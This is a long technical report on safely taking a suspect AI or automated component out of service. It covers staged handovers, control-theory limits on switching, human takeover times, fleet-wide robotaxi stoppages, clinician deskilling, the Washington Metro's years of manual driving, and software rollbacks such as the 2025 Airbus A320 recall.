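As with drills, one success is limited evidence. If the handover would go wrong in one unit in ten, a trial on a single unit misses the problem 90% of the time. But the suspect component keeps controlling the units that haven't been moved yet. If an operator moves 20 substations one at a time, an hour apart, their total wait is 190 substation-hours. Moving them in groups of 1, 4 and 15, also an hour apart, cuts the total to 34.

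Some units have to switch to the fallback at the same time. If two substations regulate the voltage on the same line and one follows the model while the other follows the fallback, they may work against each other.

The operator should skip the preparation when the harm it would allow is greater than the harm it would prevent. In the hospital example, a sudden shutdown at night added 0.03 to the risk of the changeover. The suspect alert adds 0.006 a day, so preparation is worthwhile if it takes less than five days. If the operator learns that the alert is seriously harming a patient every 12 hours, the limit on preparation falls to about 22 minutes.

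An immediate cut-off is also right if an attacker may be controlling the component, because the attacker could also use the preparation time. Even then, someone or something has to take over, such as a clinician with a hand-operated bag for a ventilated patient. In slower systems, engineers can sometimes hold the last good output for a few minutes, which removes the model from control at once and gives staff time to start the fallback. This can work for a power plant in steady conditions, but not for a car's steering.

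### Bumpless transfer

Suppose an AI model has set a power plant to 62 megawatts, and the fallback controller calculates that the plant should produce 48. A direct switch would cut output by 14 megawatts in one step, and other plants would have to make up the difference within seconds. Engineers avoid this with bumpless transfer, which starts the new controller from the old one's output. The fallback takes over at 62 megawatts and lowers the output by 2 megawatts a minute, reaching 48 after seven minutes.

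Many controllers need an internal adjustment to start at the right value. In a common type, the output is the sum of an immediate response to the current error and a running total of past errors. If the output should start at 62 megawatts and the immediate response is 5 megawatts, engineers set the running total to 57.

The fallback can't simply start from the total it built up while running in shadow. Its outputs had no effect during that time, so an error it would normally have corrected may have persisted and kept adding to the total. If the total grew by 1 megawatt a minute for half an hour, the fallback would start out 30 megawatts too high.

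A gradual transfer also prolongs the effect of the model's last decision. If 62 megawatts was the mistake, the plant produces an average of 7 megawatts too much for seven minutes, or about 0.8 megawatt-hours. That is probably harmless unless the excess overloads a line. If the rest of the grid can absorb a step of 6 megawatts, the operator can cut output to 56 megawatts at once and remove the remaining 8 over four minutes.

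Some outputs, such as a command to open or close a circuit breaker, have no intermediate value. For these, the operator can wait to switch off the model until its output matches the fallback's.

### Why switching back and forth can destabilise a system

Step 6 allows the operator to reverse a transfer, but repeated reversals are dangerous because two controllers that are each stable alone can make a system unstable when control alternates between them.

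Engineers analyse this with a Lyapunov function, a number that measures how far the system is from its target and falls steadily while one controller is in charge. Each controller has its own. Suppose a system has two errors, x and y, and the first controller's measure is x² + 4y² while the second's is 4x² + y². If x is 1 and y is 0 when the second controller takes over, the first measure is 1 and the second is 4. The second controller then reduces its own measure, but it may do so by turning the error in x into an error in y. If control switches back when x is 0 and y is just under 2, the second measure has fallen to just under 4, but the first has risen from 1 to almost 16.

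The factor by which a switch can raise the measure is μ, here 4. For measures of the form xᵀPx, like the one for the pendulum, *Stabilizing switching signals for switched linear systems* (2013) gives a formula for the smallest valid μ, so engineers can calculate it in advance. If the measure falls at a rate λ between switches, and each controller stays in charge for a time τ, one period and one switch together multiply it by at most

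μe^(−λτ)

This is below 1, so the errors shrink in the long run, when

τ > ln μ / λ

With μ at 4 and λ at 0.2 per second, the minimum is 1.386 / 0.2, or about 7 seconds.

| Time between switches | Largest change per switch | Largest change after ten switches |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | × 1.47 | × 48 |
| 7 seconds | × 0.99 | × 0.87 |
| 10 seconds | × 0.54 | × 0.002 |

These are worst cases, and a real system may tolerate faster switching. The condition also holds if switches are τ apart only on average. *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2023) defines τ as an average dwell time if the number of switches in a period of length T is at most N₀ + T/τ, where N₀ allows for an occasional burst. With N₀ at 3 and τ at 7 seconds, control could switch up to 11 times in a minute.

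The errors would still die out eventually, but three switches in quick succession could first multiply the measure by 64, making the errors roughly eight times as large. Protective equipment might disconnect the plant before they shrank. A fixed minimum wait between switches is therefore safer for a live removal than an average wait.

An operator that has found a safe minimum wait between switches by some other method should not assume that waits averaging that length are safe either. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) describes a system that is stable if every wait exceeds a certain length, but not if the waits only average that length.

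The wait depends on how fast the system settles. If λ were 0.2 per minute, the wait would be seven minutes. Staff can write this wait into the plan as the minimum time before reversing a transfer, with an exception for immediate danger. A gap between a monitor's two switching thresholds, like the one used on the pendulum, also helps, but it does not guarantee a minimum wait.

### Handing control to people

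A person can be given control instantly but needs longer to understand the situation. The crash of Air France flight 447 on 1 June 2009 shows how badly a sudden handover can go, although its autopilot was conventional automation rather than AI. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, described the sequence of events in its 2012 final report.

The Airbus A330 was cruising at about 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. About eight minutes after the captain left the cockpit to rest, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. When the readings stopped agreeing, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls dropped to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

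The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected, killing everyone on board.

The left-hand airspeed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and all the airspeed readings were valid again after about a minute. Keeping roughly the same pitch and engine power should have kept the aircraft flying in the meantime. The BEA concluded that the startle effect played a major part in the loss of control. The two pilots had not trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. They also depended on the same faulty readings that had made the autopilot disconnect, so the fallback shared a flaw with the autopilot it replaced.

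Driving researchers have measured how long people need to take over from automation. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, many of them using urgent situations, and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. Steady control takes longer. In *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering.

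| What the researchers measured | Time | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to take over | 2.7 seconds | 81 metres |
| Slowest driver with no emergency | 25.7 seconds | 771 metres |
| Time to steer steadily | 35 to 40 seconds | 1,050 to 1,200 metres |

If a plan allows only the average time to take over, many of the people it depends on will not be ready. For example, if a car hands over control ten seconds before it reaches a lane closure, a driver who needs 2.7 seconds has time to spare, but one who needs 25 will not be ready when the car gets there. The operator should plan for the slowest person likely to be on duty, and measure how long that person takes to perform well, not just to touch the controls.

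These figures come mostly from simulators, and grid operators and nurses do different work. A planned removal can avoid much of what went wrong on flight 447. Before the switch, while the component is still in control, the person taking over can follow the system for a while and say aloud what it is doing and what they would do next. If they are badly wrong about the situation, they aren't ready. Staff can also learn beforehand which readings are suspect and what to leave unchanged for the first few minutes.

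### When a stop causes the injury

A robotaxi usually has nobody on board who can take over, so its software has to stop the car. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), it then misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over with her pinned underneath. It dragged her 20 feet, and she was severely injured.

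After a collision, Cruise's software pulled the car over out of traffic in many cases and kept it where it was in others. According to Cruise's recall report to NHTSA, the choice depended on factors such as who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The engineering consultancy Exponent found that the car that struck and dragged a pedestrian had misjudged her location, the part of the car that hit her, and its own position (Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*).

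Pulling over was therefore safe only if the car perceived its surroundings correctly. The recall covered 950 units, and NHTSA warned that moving further after a crash can injure someone or cause another collision. A car whose perception is already suspect should probably stay still after any impact until a person has checked around and underneath it.

That rule would be dangerous as a general policy for switching cars off, because staying still has its own risks. When an automated car can't continue, it should reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". According to Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, the standard example was originally a stop on the shoulder or elsewhere outside an active lane, but the concept has since become "rather hopelessly confused". Some people now use the term for a car that has stopped in its lane.

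### When a whole fleet stops

Other drivers can usually get around one car stopped in a lane, but hundreds of stopped cars can block a city's streets. The two largest recent cases give an idea of what abruptly removing a suspect model could do, although neither began with a decision to remove one.

#### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars sent so many confirmation requests that the remote staff fell behind, and some cars waited at the junctions.

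Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that it detected the first dark signals at about noon and had few problems until about 5 p.m., when requests began to rise sharply. It suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area, and the fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Those stops total at least 53 hours, though Waymo points out that ordinary congestion caused some of them.

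SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, said more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this seems to be a count of stops, not cars. According to its account of a March 2026 hearing, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. In one case, Waymo took almost an hour to respond to the city. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote workers it has per car.

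People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and emergency workers moved at least two of the cars. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, complained that responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles" (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*).

Suppose 800 cars are on the road and the remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. If each car asks for help once an hour, about 13 requests arrive every minute and nobody waits long. If each moving car asks once every ten minutes, 80 requests arrive every minute at first, and the queue grows until half the fleet is standing still, with each stopped car waiting ten minutes for an answer.

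This is also a handover to people, and it fails because every car needs help from the same few people at once. Waymo says it has since set up an alert for sudden rises in these requests and a way to notify its cars that an area has lost power, which reduces the number of requests. An operator planning a removal should calculate the load on its remote staff for the whole fleet, since a drill with one car would not create a queue.

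More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. The cars cannot do this if the operator switches off the driving software as soon as they stop. At half an hour per car, 50 drivers would need more than eight hours to collect 829 cars. Even a suspect model may therefore be the best way to clear the streets, provided that its fault does not make short, slow trips dangerous.

#### Wuhan, March 2026

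On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Police received the first calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026). Some passengers were in the cars for nearly two hours, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

The doors opened, but getting out was not always safe because some cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides (NDTV's *Passengers Stranded In Moving Traffic After Robotaxi Outage In China's Wuhan*). One passenger said he called customer service more than a dozen times over half an hour before getting through, and was told to stay in the car. After an hour he called the police, who found someone to drive the car to a place where he could get out (Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis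 Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers*, 2026).

Police reported no injuries and blamed a "system failure". Baidu had not published the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The 凤凰网科技 column *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers and stopped where they were, leading to several rear-end collisions. This account fits what customer service told one passenger about a network fault, but it remains unconfirmed.

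| | San Francisco | Wuhan |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 829 drove in the area; the number that stopped is unknown | At least 100 stopped |
| Duration | 1,593 stops of two minutes or more | Nearly two hours for some passengers |
| Clearing the cars | Over 96% of stops ended with the car driving on; at least 63 retrievals by hand | Police and company staff went out to the cars |
| Emergency services | Ambulance delayed 40 minutes; firefighters blocked at two fires | Police had to help passengers leave |
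| Cause | Backlog of requests to remote staff | "System failure", with no published explanation |

If the column is right about Wuhan, each car responded to the lost connection as its designers intended, and the harm came from all of them doing so at once on fast roads. According to the column, a draft Chinese national standard would require cars to cope with a lost connection using their own systems. This requirement would also protect against a removal order that cuts the connection while the cars are still on the road.

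A car with a suspect driving model on a ring road can either drive to an exit or stop in its lane and wait for rescue. If leaving the road takes five minutes and a rescue takes two hours, stopping in the lane is safer only if each minute there carries less than a twenty-fourth of the risk of a minute's driving. With most faults, the car should leave the ring road before stopping.

#### Withdrawing a fleet in stages

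Waymo's eventual response in San Francisco resembled the live procedure. It stopped offering rides, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. The order in which cars leave matters because stopped cars can block one another. Stanford CIS saw this in images from that evening and suggested that some robotaxis might have to move before others could. An operator could begin with the cars near hospitals and fire stations and those that hold up the most traffic.

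The withdrawal also has to finish before the cars run out of power. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic around San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of battery and had to be towed (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). The city's mayor wrote in a letter quoted by KQED that cars stuck in travel lanes had blocked key streets and trapped shuttle buses.

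An operator with some warning can start by reducing the number of cars on the road. Waymo tracked the forecast and took some of its fleet off the road before it suspended service for the storm of 18 November 2026 (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). An operator that suspects a faulty model could similarly hold back cars that are already at the depot while engineers run tests. This strands nobody and leaves fewer cars to bring back if the tests confirm the fault.

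## Running the service without it

After the handover, the fallback may have to do the component's work for weeks, and in one case it did so for 16 years. A removal that went smoothly can still fail later if the staff can't keep up with the work, have lost the skill to do it, or depend on another tool that needed the component.

### Whether the staff can keep up

Suppose a hospital receives 450 scans a day and has eight radiologists who can each spend 420 minutes a day reading them, or 3,360 minutes in total. With an AI model's help, each scan takes six minutes, so the day's scans take 2,700 minutes. Without the model, each scan takes nine minutes, so they take 4,050 minutes. The radiologists can then read only 373 scans a day, and the backlog grows by about 77 scans a day.

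Hardly anyone would notice on the first day, but after ten working days the backlog would be 767 scans, about two days' work for the whole department. Once the model was back, the radiologists would have 660 minutes a day to spare, enough for 110 extra scans, so they would need another seven days to catch up.

If unaided reading takes longer than about 7.5 minutes a scan (3,360 minutes / 450 scans), the backlog will keep growing for as long as the model is out. A drill can measure the reading time, but it should last several days, because people can read faster for a morning than they can sustain.

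| Remedy | What it takes in the example | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| More staff | Two more radiologists | Their pay, and a shortage wherever they came from |
| Overtime | 86 minutes a day from each radiologist | Tired readers, who may miss more |
| Fewer scans | Postponing 77 a day, about one in six | Later diagnoses, and a queue of postponed patients |
| Faster reading | 7.5 minutes a scan instead of 9 | Probably more missed findings |
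| Partial use of the model | Keeping it for at least 230 of the 450 scans | Whatever risk the fault poses for those scans |

The hospital could also close the gap by combining these options, for example with one extra radiologist and half an hour's overtime from all nine. The last row shows why a restriction can be much easier to sustain than a removal. If the suspected fault affects only children's scans, and there are fewer than 220 of those a day, the hospital can read them without the model indefinitely.

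Reading urgent scans first shifts the wait to routine scans, but it doesn't shrink the backlog. If 150 of the 450 scans are urgent, the radiologists can read all of them the same day and still get through 223 of the 300 routine ones. After ten days, a new routine scan would wait about three and a half days. If the suspect model also picked out the urgent scans, staff now have to sort them. At one minute each, that takes 450 minutes a day, which is longer than one radiologist's working day.

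The nine-minute estimate also assumes that the radiologists have kept in practice. If they have slowed to ten minutes a scan, the backlog grows by 114 scans a day instead of 77.

### Whether the staff still have the skill

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill by working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI tool can mark suspected adenomas on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Zhou (2025) summarises its design and results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

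After introducing an AI tool in late 2021, the centres used it for some colonoscopies but not others, depending on the date. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, and compared the three months before the tool arrived with the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the tool arrived and in 22.4% of 648 procedures afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

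At a hospital that does 1,000 colonoscopies a month, a drop of six percentage points would mean 60 fewer patients a month with an adenoma found. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Doctors did not find fewer advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind. They found 0.062 per procedure before and 0.063 after.

Because the study was observational, something other than lost skill could explain the drop. Zhou notes that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking while they withdrew the camera. But the later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference should have raised detection.

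Workload is a more serious objection. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits. An operator would want to know which it was, since doctors might resume their old habits within days but would need retraining to recover a lost skill.

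The results with AI give the workload explanation some support. Healthcare in Europe's *Using AI support makes endoscopists lose skills, study finds* reports that doctors in the same study found adenomas in 25.3% of the procedures they did with the tool, which is also below the 28.4% from before they had it. Lost skill could explain this only if the tool made up for about half of the loss, whereas a heavier workload would lower detection rates both with and without the tool.

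#### What happened when doctors gave the tool up

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, so the study did not test removal. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did test it in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with an AI tool. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The trial counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

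| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the tool was gone. Inexperienced doctors did better while they had it and lost some of that gain afterwards. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI.

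The trial doesn't rule out a loss, though. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the change includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were also gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a decline, and three of them did 25 or fewer procedures after removal. An average over months could also hide a bad first week, when an operator most needs the fallback to work.

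Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese hospital that put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Over three years, detection in the other rooms also held steady. As in Norway, ordinary learning over such a long period could have offset a loss.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. The Polish researchers call their work hypothesis-generating and have asked for proper trials. The loss is therefore plausible but unproven, and a hospital should measure its own staff's skill instead of using a figure from Poland or Norway. The hospital would need about 820 unaided procedures in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%.

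Keeping staff in practice is less of a burden than discovering, after the AI is removed, that they can no longer work well without it. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well staff perform with and without it. For the radiologists in the example, reading one scan in ten without the model would take an extra 135 minutes a day across the department. They could fit this in while the model is in use, when they have 660 minutes to spare, but they would have no spare time after its removal.

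### Washington's 16 years of manual driving

The longest recent removal of this kind, on the Washington Metro, involved conventional automation rather than AI. One system drove the trains, and another, called train protection, detected trains on the track and kept them apart.

On 22 June 2009, a Red Line train hit the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the federal accident report, describes how a stray electrical signal mimicked the signal for an empty track, so the protection system did not detect the stopped train.

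Metro responded by having operators drive every train by hand. This removed the automatic driving system, but the fault was in train detection, which manual driving also relied on. Hohmann (2009) reported in the Washington Post that operators now chose the speed themselves but still relied on the control system for information about the track ahead. An alert operator might have seen a stopped train in time, so the change probably helped a little. To address the fault itself, engineers began checking records from all 3,000 track circuits twice a day for trains that had disappeared, and by October 2009 they had replaced four modules with symptoms like those at Fort Totten.

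#### The long way back

Metro had driven its trains by hand before, from March 1999 to November 2000, while it replaced faulty relays. This time the return to automatic driving took far longer. The Federal Transit Administration's *Stop Signal Overrun Investigation* (2016) described automatic driving as restored on the Red Line for eight-car trains at peak hours. But WTOP's *10 years since Red Line crash* (2019) says that Metro had "quickly and quietly scrapped" a return announced in 2015 and still had no schedule for another.

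By 2023 Metro was trying to bring back automatic driving. DCist's *metrorail safety commission says automatic train operation not ready* reported that Metro's independent overseer, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), objected that some trains had received speed commands above the intended limit and some had run through stations without stopping. Automatic driving returned to the Red Line on 15 December 2024 and to the whole system on 15 June 2025.

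By then most operators had never worked with automatic driving, according to WTOP's *How do Metro trains transition from manual to automatic modes?* (2024), so Metro had to train them to supervise it. They also need to keep practicing manual driving, because Metro still uses it in bad weather, when trains share a single track, and when people are working on the line.

#### What manual driving changed

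From mid-December 2024 until May 2025, the Red Line ran automatically while all the other lines stayed manual, which allows a rough comparison. The figures come mainly from *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025) by WMATA, the authority that runs Metro. An overrun here means a train stopped beyond the end of the platform. The manual-driving rates are estimates based on the system's 1.15 million stops a month.

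| 15 December 2024 to early April 2025 | Manual | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Station overruns | 90, about one in 39,000 stops | 212, about one in 3,200 stops |
| Red signals passed | 3 | 0 |
| Red Line, end to end | 70 minutes | 66 minutes |

People were much better than the automatic system at stopping trains in the right place. A train that overruns a station can hit someone working on the track, or leave passengers unable to use all the doors in an emergency. According to WMSC's *Minutes* (2025) for its April meeting, the commission said automatic driving was increasing this risk and refused to let automatic driving spread to other lines.

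Some overruns came from the operators. WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025) lists two buttons as possible causes, one that stops automatic driving and one that cancels a station stop. Metro retrained its operators and began disabling the cancel button. Another cluster of overruns occurred at Judiciary Square station because trains falsely detected a marker on the track. From mid-March to early April, the overrun rate under automatic driving fell to about one in 10,000 stops, still about four times the rate under manual driving. In June, WMSC approved the remaining lines on six conditions, including further work on overruns. That August, technicians lowered the approach speed at one problem station, according to WMSC's *Arlington Cemetery Train Approach Speed Adjustment* (2025).

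In some manual modes, a train could pass a red signal at just under 15 miles an hour without the brakes coming on. The Federal Transit Administration counted 68 passed stop signals between January 2012 and July 2016. None led to a collision between trains, but three times a train or maintenance vehicle came within seconds of hitting a passenger train or workers. There is no comparable count from before 2009, so it is unknown how many of these incidents manual driving caused.

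Metro presented the zero in the table as a benefit of automation, but it is weak evidence. If manual driving would have produced one passed red signal on average on the Red Line in that time, the chance of seeing none was still more than one in three. Trains also kept passing red signals. WMSC's *Automatic Train Protection (ATP) Cut Out Inspection* (2026) counts 12 passed red signals in 2025 and six in the first 98 days of 2026, when the whole system had automatic driving. WMSC calls the increase statistically significant, but at the 2025 rate, six or more in 98 days would happen by chance about one time in nine.

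Manual trips were jerkier and slower than automatic ones. In 2009 a Metro spokeswoman estimated that manual driving added a couple of minutes to a trip from one end of a line to the other. WMATA's *Metro to launch Automatic Train Operation on the Blue, Orange, and Silver* (2025) puts the total saving on the Red Line at eight minutes by June 2025, and at one to three minutes on the other lines. Metro also raised its top speeds while bringing back automatic driving, so not all of the saving came from automation. Metro expected automatic driving at full speed to save about $7 million a year in operating costs.

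#### When the fallback becomes routine

Train protection can also fail, and Metro has strict rules for driving without it. Passengers must get off, the train must have a section of track to itself, and it must normally stay at or below 15 miles an hour. On the evening of 18 February 2026, four trains in a row lost their speed commands at Capitol South station, and a controller let each operator switch the protection off.

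The controller followed the rules for the first train. The next three, all within half an hour, kept their passengers on board and got no speed restriction, although each had its own section of track. WMSC also found that the rulebook contradicted itself about what kind of track protection a train needed. Two days later, a train near West Falls Church passed a red signal with its protection off. WMSC lists the operator's failure to keep to the required speed as a contributing factor.

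The controller knew the procedure and had just used it, so more training might not have helped. A hospital that has removed its deterioration alert can expect similar lapses when nurses reach the third week of hourly checks. Someone should count the checks nurses actually make, because the fallback's safety was calculated assuming they make all of them.

### When people don't know a tool is off

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The final report of the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) describes two control rooms that had lost important software, none of it AI, that afternoon without their staff knowing.

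One control room belonged to MISO, which coordinated the grid across much of the Midwest. MISO used a state estimator, a program that combines measurements from across the grid into one consistent picture. A second program used that picture to work out what would happen if a line failed. At about 12:15 p.m., the estimator produced a bad result because it had the wrong status for one line. An analyst turned off the estimator's automatic runs, which happened every five minutes, to look for the problem. The analyst fixed it but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on before going to lunch.

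MISO staff discovered this at about 2:40 p.m. The estimator then failed again because it had no information about another line that was out of service in Ohio. The two programs were effectively unavailable until 3:41 p.m., almost three and a half hours after the first bad result, so MISO could not give early warning.

Meanwhile FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, had lost its alarm system shortly after 2:14 p.m. The operators saw no new alarms, just as on a quiet day. FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted a failed server but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working. Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three major lines touched trees and shut down. Staff in neighbouring control rooms rang to ask about problems, but FirstEnergy's operators trusted their screens until it was too late to prevent the collapse, which began soon after 4 p.m.

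FirstEnergy had also let trees grow too close to its lines, so the lost tools were not the only cause. But the operators could have coped better if they had known the tools were down. They could have telephoned substations, watched the lines one by one, and asked MISO to do the same.

Control rooms still lose these tools. NERC, which sets the grid's reliability standards, has collected reports of such outages since 2013. Its guide *Risks and Mitigations for Losing EMS Functions* lists the most common kind as loss of the state estimator or of the program that tests for line failures. None of the outages it analysed had directly interrupted supply to customers. This suggests a well-prepared control room can manage without the tools for a while, though most outages happen on days when little else goes wrong.

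Deliberately removing an AI component can cause the same confusion. If a ward's screen shows no deterioration alerts, a nurse starting a night shift may conclude that all the patients are stable. The screen should show that the alert is off and what to do instead, and should never display the model's last output as if it were current. Programs that used the output also need correcting. For example, the radiology department's booking software may keep accepting 450 scans a day because it still assumes that each takes six minutes. Whoever switches the model off should correct that setting the same day. They should also record every automatic function that engineers disable while testing the model, along with the name of the person who has to turn it back on.

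## Installing an earlier or repaired version

An operator can stop relying on the fallback once it has a trusted version of the model, either earlier or repaired. The earlier version is usually ready first and, unlike a repair, has already worked in service. Rollback is the right choice if an update introduced the fault, the earlier version still works with current data and the surrounding systems, and its own known defects are tolerable.

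### Checks before a rollback

The order below starts with the checks that can rule out a rollback most quickly.

1. Find out whether the fault arrived with the update, by running both versions on the same recent inputs. If the earlier version makes the same errors, going back to it won't help.
2. Make sure the earlier version still exists. An operator that runs its own models can keep copies. With a hosted model, usually only the supplier has a copy, and suppliers regularly retire old versions. If the old version is gone, the operator has to stay on the fallback or find a different model and test it like any new component. The contract should therefore state how long the supplier will keep the previous version running.
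3. Check that the earlier version fits the systems around it. Suppose a hospital's laboratory changed its unit for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, and engineers adapted the model in the same update. A healthy patient's result went from 1 (milligrams per decilitre) to 88 (micromoles per litre). The earlier version would read 88 in the old unit and treat the patient as having extreme kidney failure.
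4. Test it on recent cases with known outcomes, since it learned from older data.
5. List every defect that later updates fixed, because a rollback brings them back. Security holes need particular care. Once a supplier has released a fix, attackers can compare the two versions to find the hole, so the earlier version may be more dangerous now than when it was first in use. Engineers may be able to add the security fix alone to the earlier version, or cut it off from outside networks.
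6. Install it on one unit first. After installing it on the rest, check which version every unit is actually running.

Most earlier versions are worse in some way, so deciding whether one is tolerable means comparing it with the suspect version. Suppose an image-reading model missed 3% of bleeds before an update, and the new version misses 2% if it is sound and 8% if it has the suspected fault. If the probability of a fault is q, the new version's expected miss rate is 2 + 6q per cent, which exceeds 3% when q is above one in six. At a q of 0.3 it is 3.8%, so the hospital should roll back, even though the earlier version is worse than a sound new one.

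Some operators avoid an update for years. Ostrower (2026) reported in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions* that US airlines had kept nearly decade-old flight management software on their 737 MAX aircraft because of glitches in the latest version. Boeing rolled back the software to keep delivering aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Rolling Back 737 Software To Keep MAX Deliveries Flowing*. On 2 October 2026, the FAA decided that one of the glitches, which can appear when a crew breaks off a landing, was not a safety risk because pilots keep full control. The old version may not be an option for two newer models, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, because they rely on the latest software.

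### The Airbus A320 rollback of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 from Cancun to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. The Airbus A320 lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to the US accident investigators' preliminary report, reposted as *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four or five seconds, and the crew diverted to Tampa. The drop probably happened as control switched between two flight-control computers, according to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*.

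JetBlue replaced one of these computers, an elevator aileron computer (ELAC), and the aircraft then passed its tests, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Airbus's analysis pointed to a software version called L104, which left the computer vulnerable to solar flares, so if the replacement ran the same software, the aircraft was no safer.

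EASA issued an emergency directive the same day. Airlines had to replace or modify every computer running L104 before the aircraft's next flight, in most cases by going back to the previous version, L103+. They could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work. The directive came out at 8 p.m. UTC, according to Nation Thailand's *AirAsia completes Airbus A320 software rollback within 24 hours under EASA directive* (2025), and took effect about 28 hours later, at 23:59 UTC on 29 November, according to Runway Girl Network. The American version applied from the day an operator received it.

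Around 6,000 aircraft potentially needed the correction, more than half of the A320 family in service. Hepher, Lampert and Catchpole reported in *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025) that mechanics could load the earlier software in roughly two hours on about two-thirds of these aircraft. Hundreds of others might need new hardware, which would take much longer. Some of the computers cannot load new software while installed, so mechanics had to swap the whole unit. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated three hours of labour per aircraft, costing $255 excluding parts, for about 550 aircraft on the US register.

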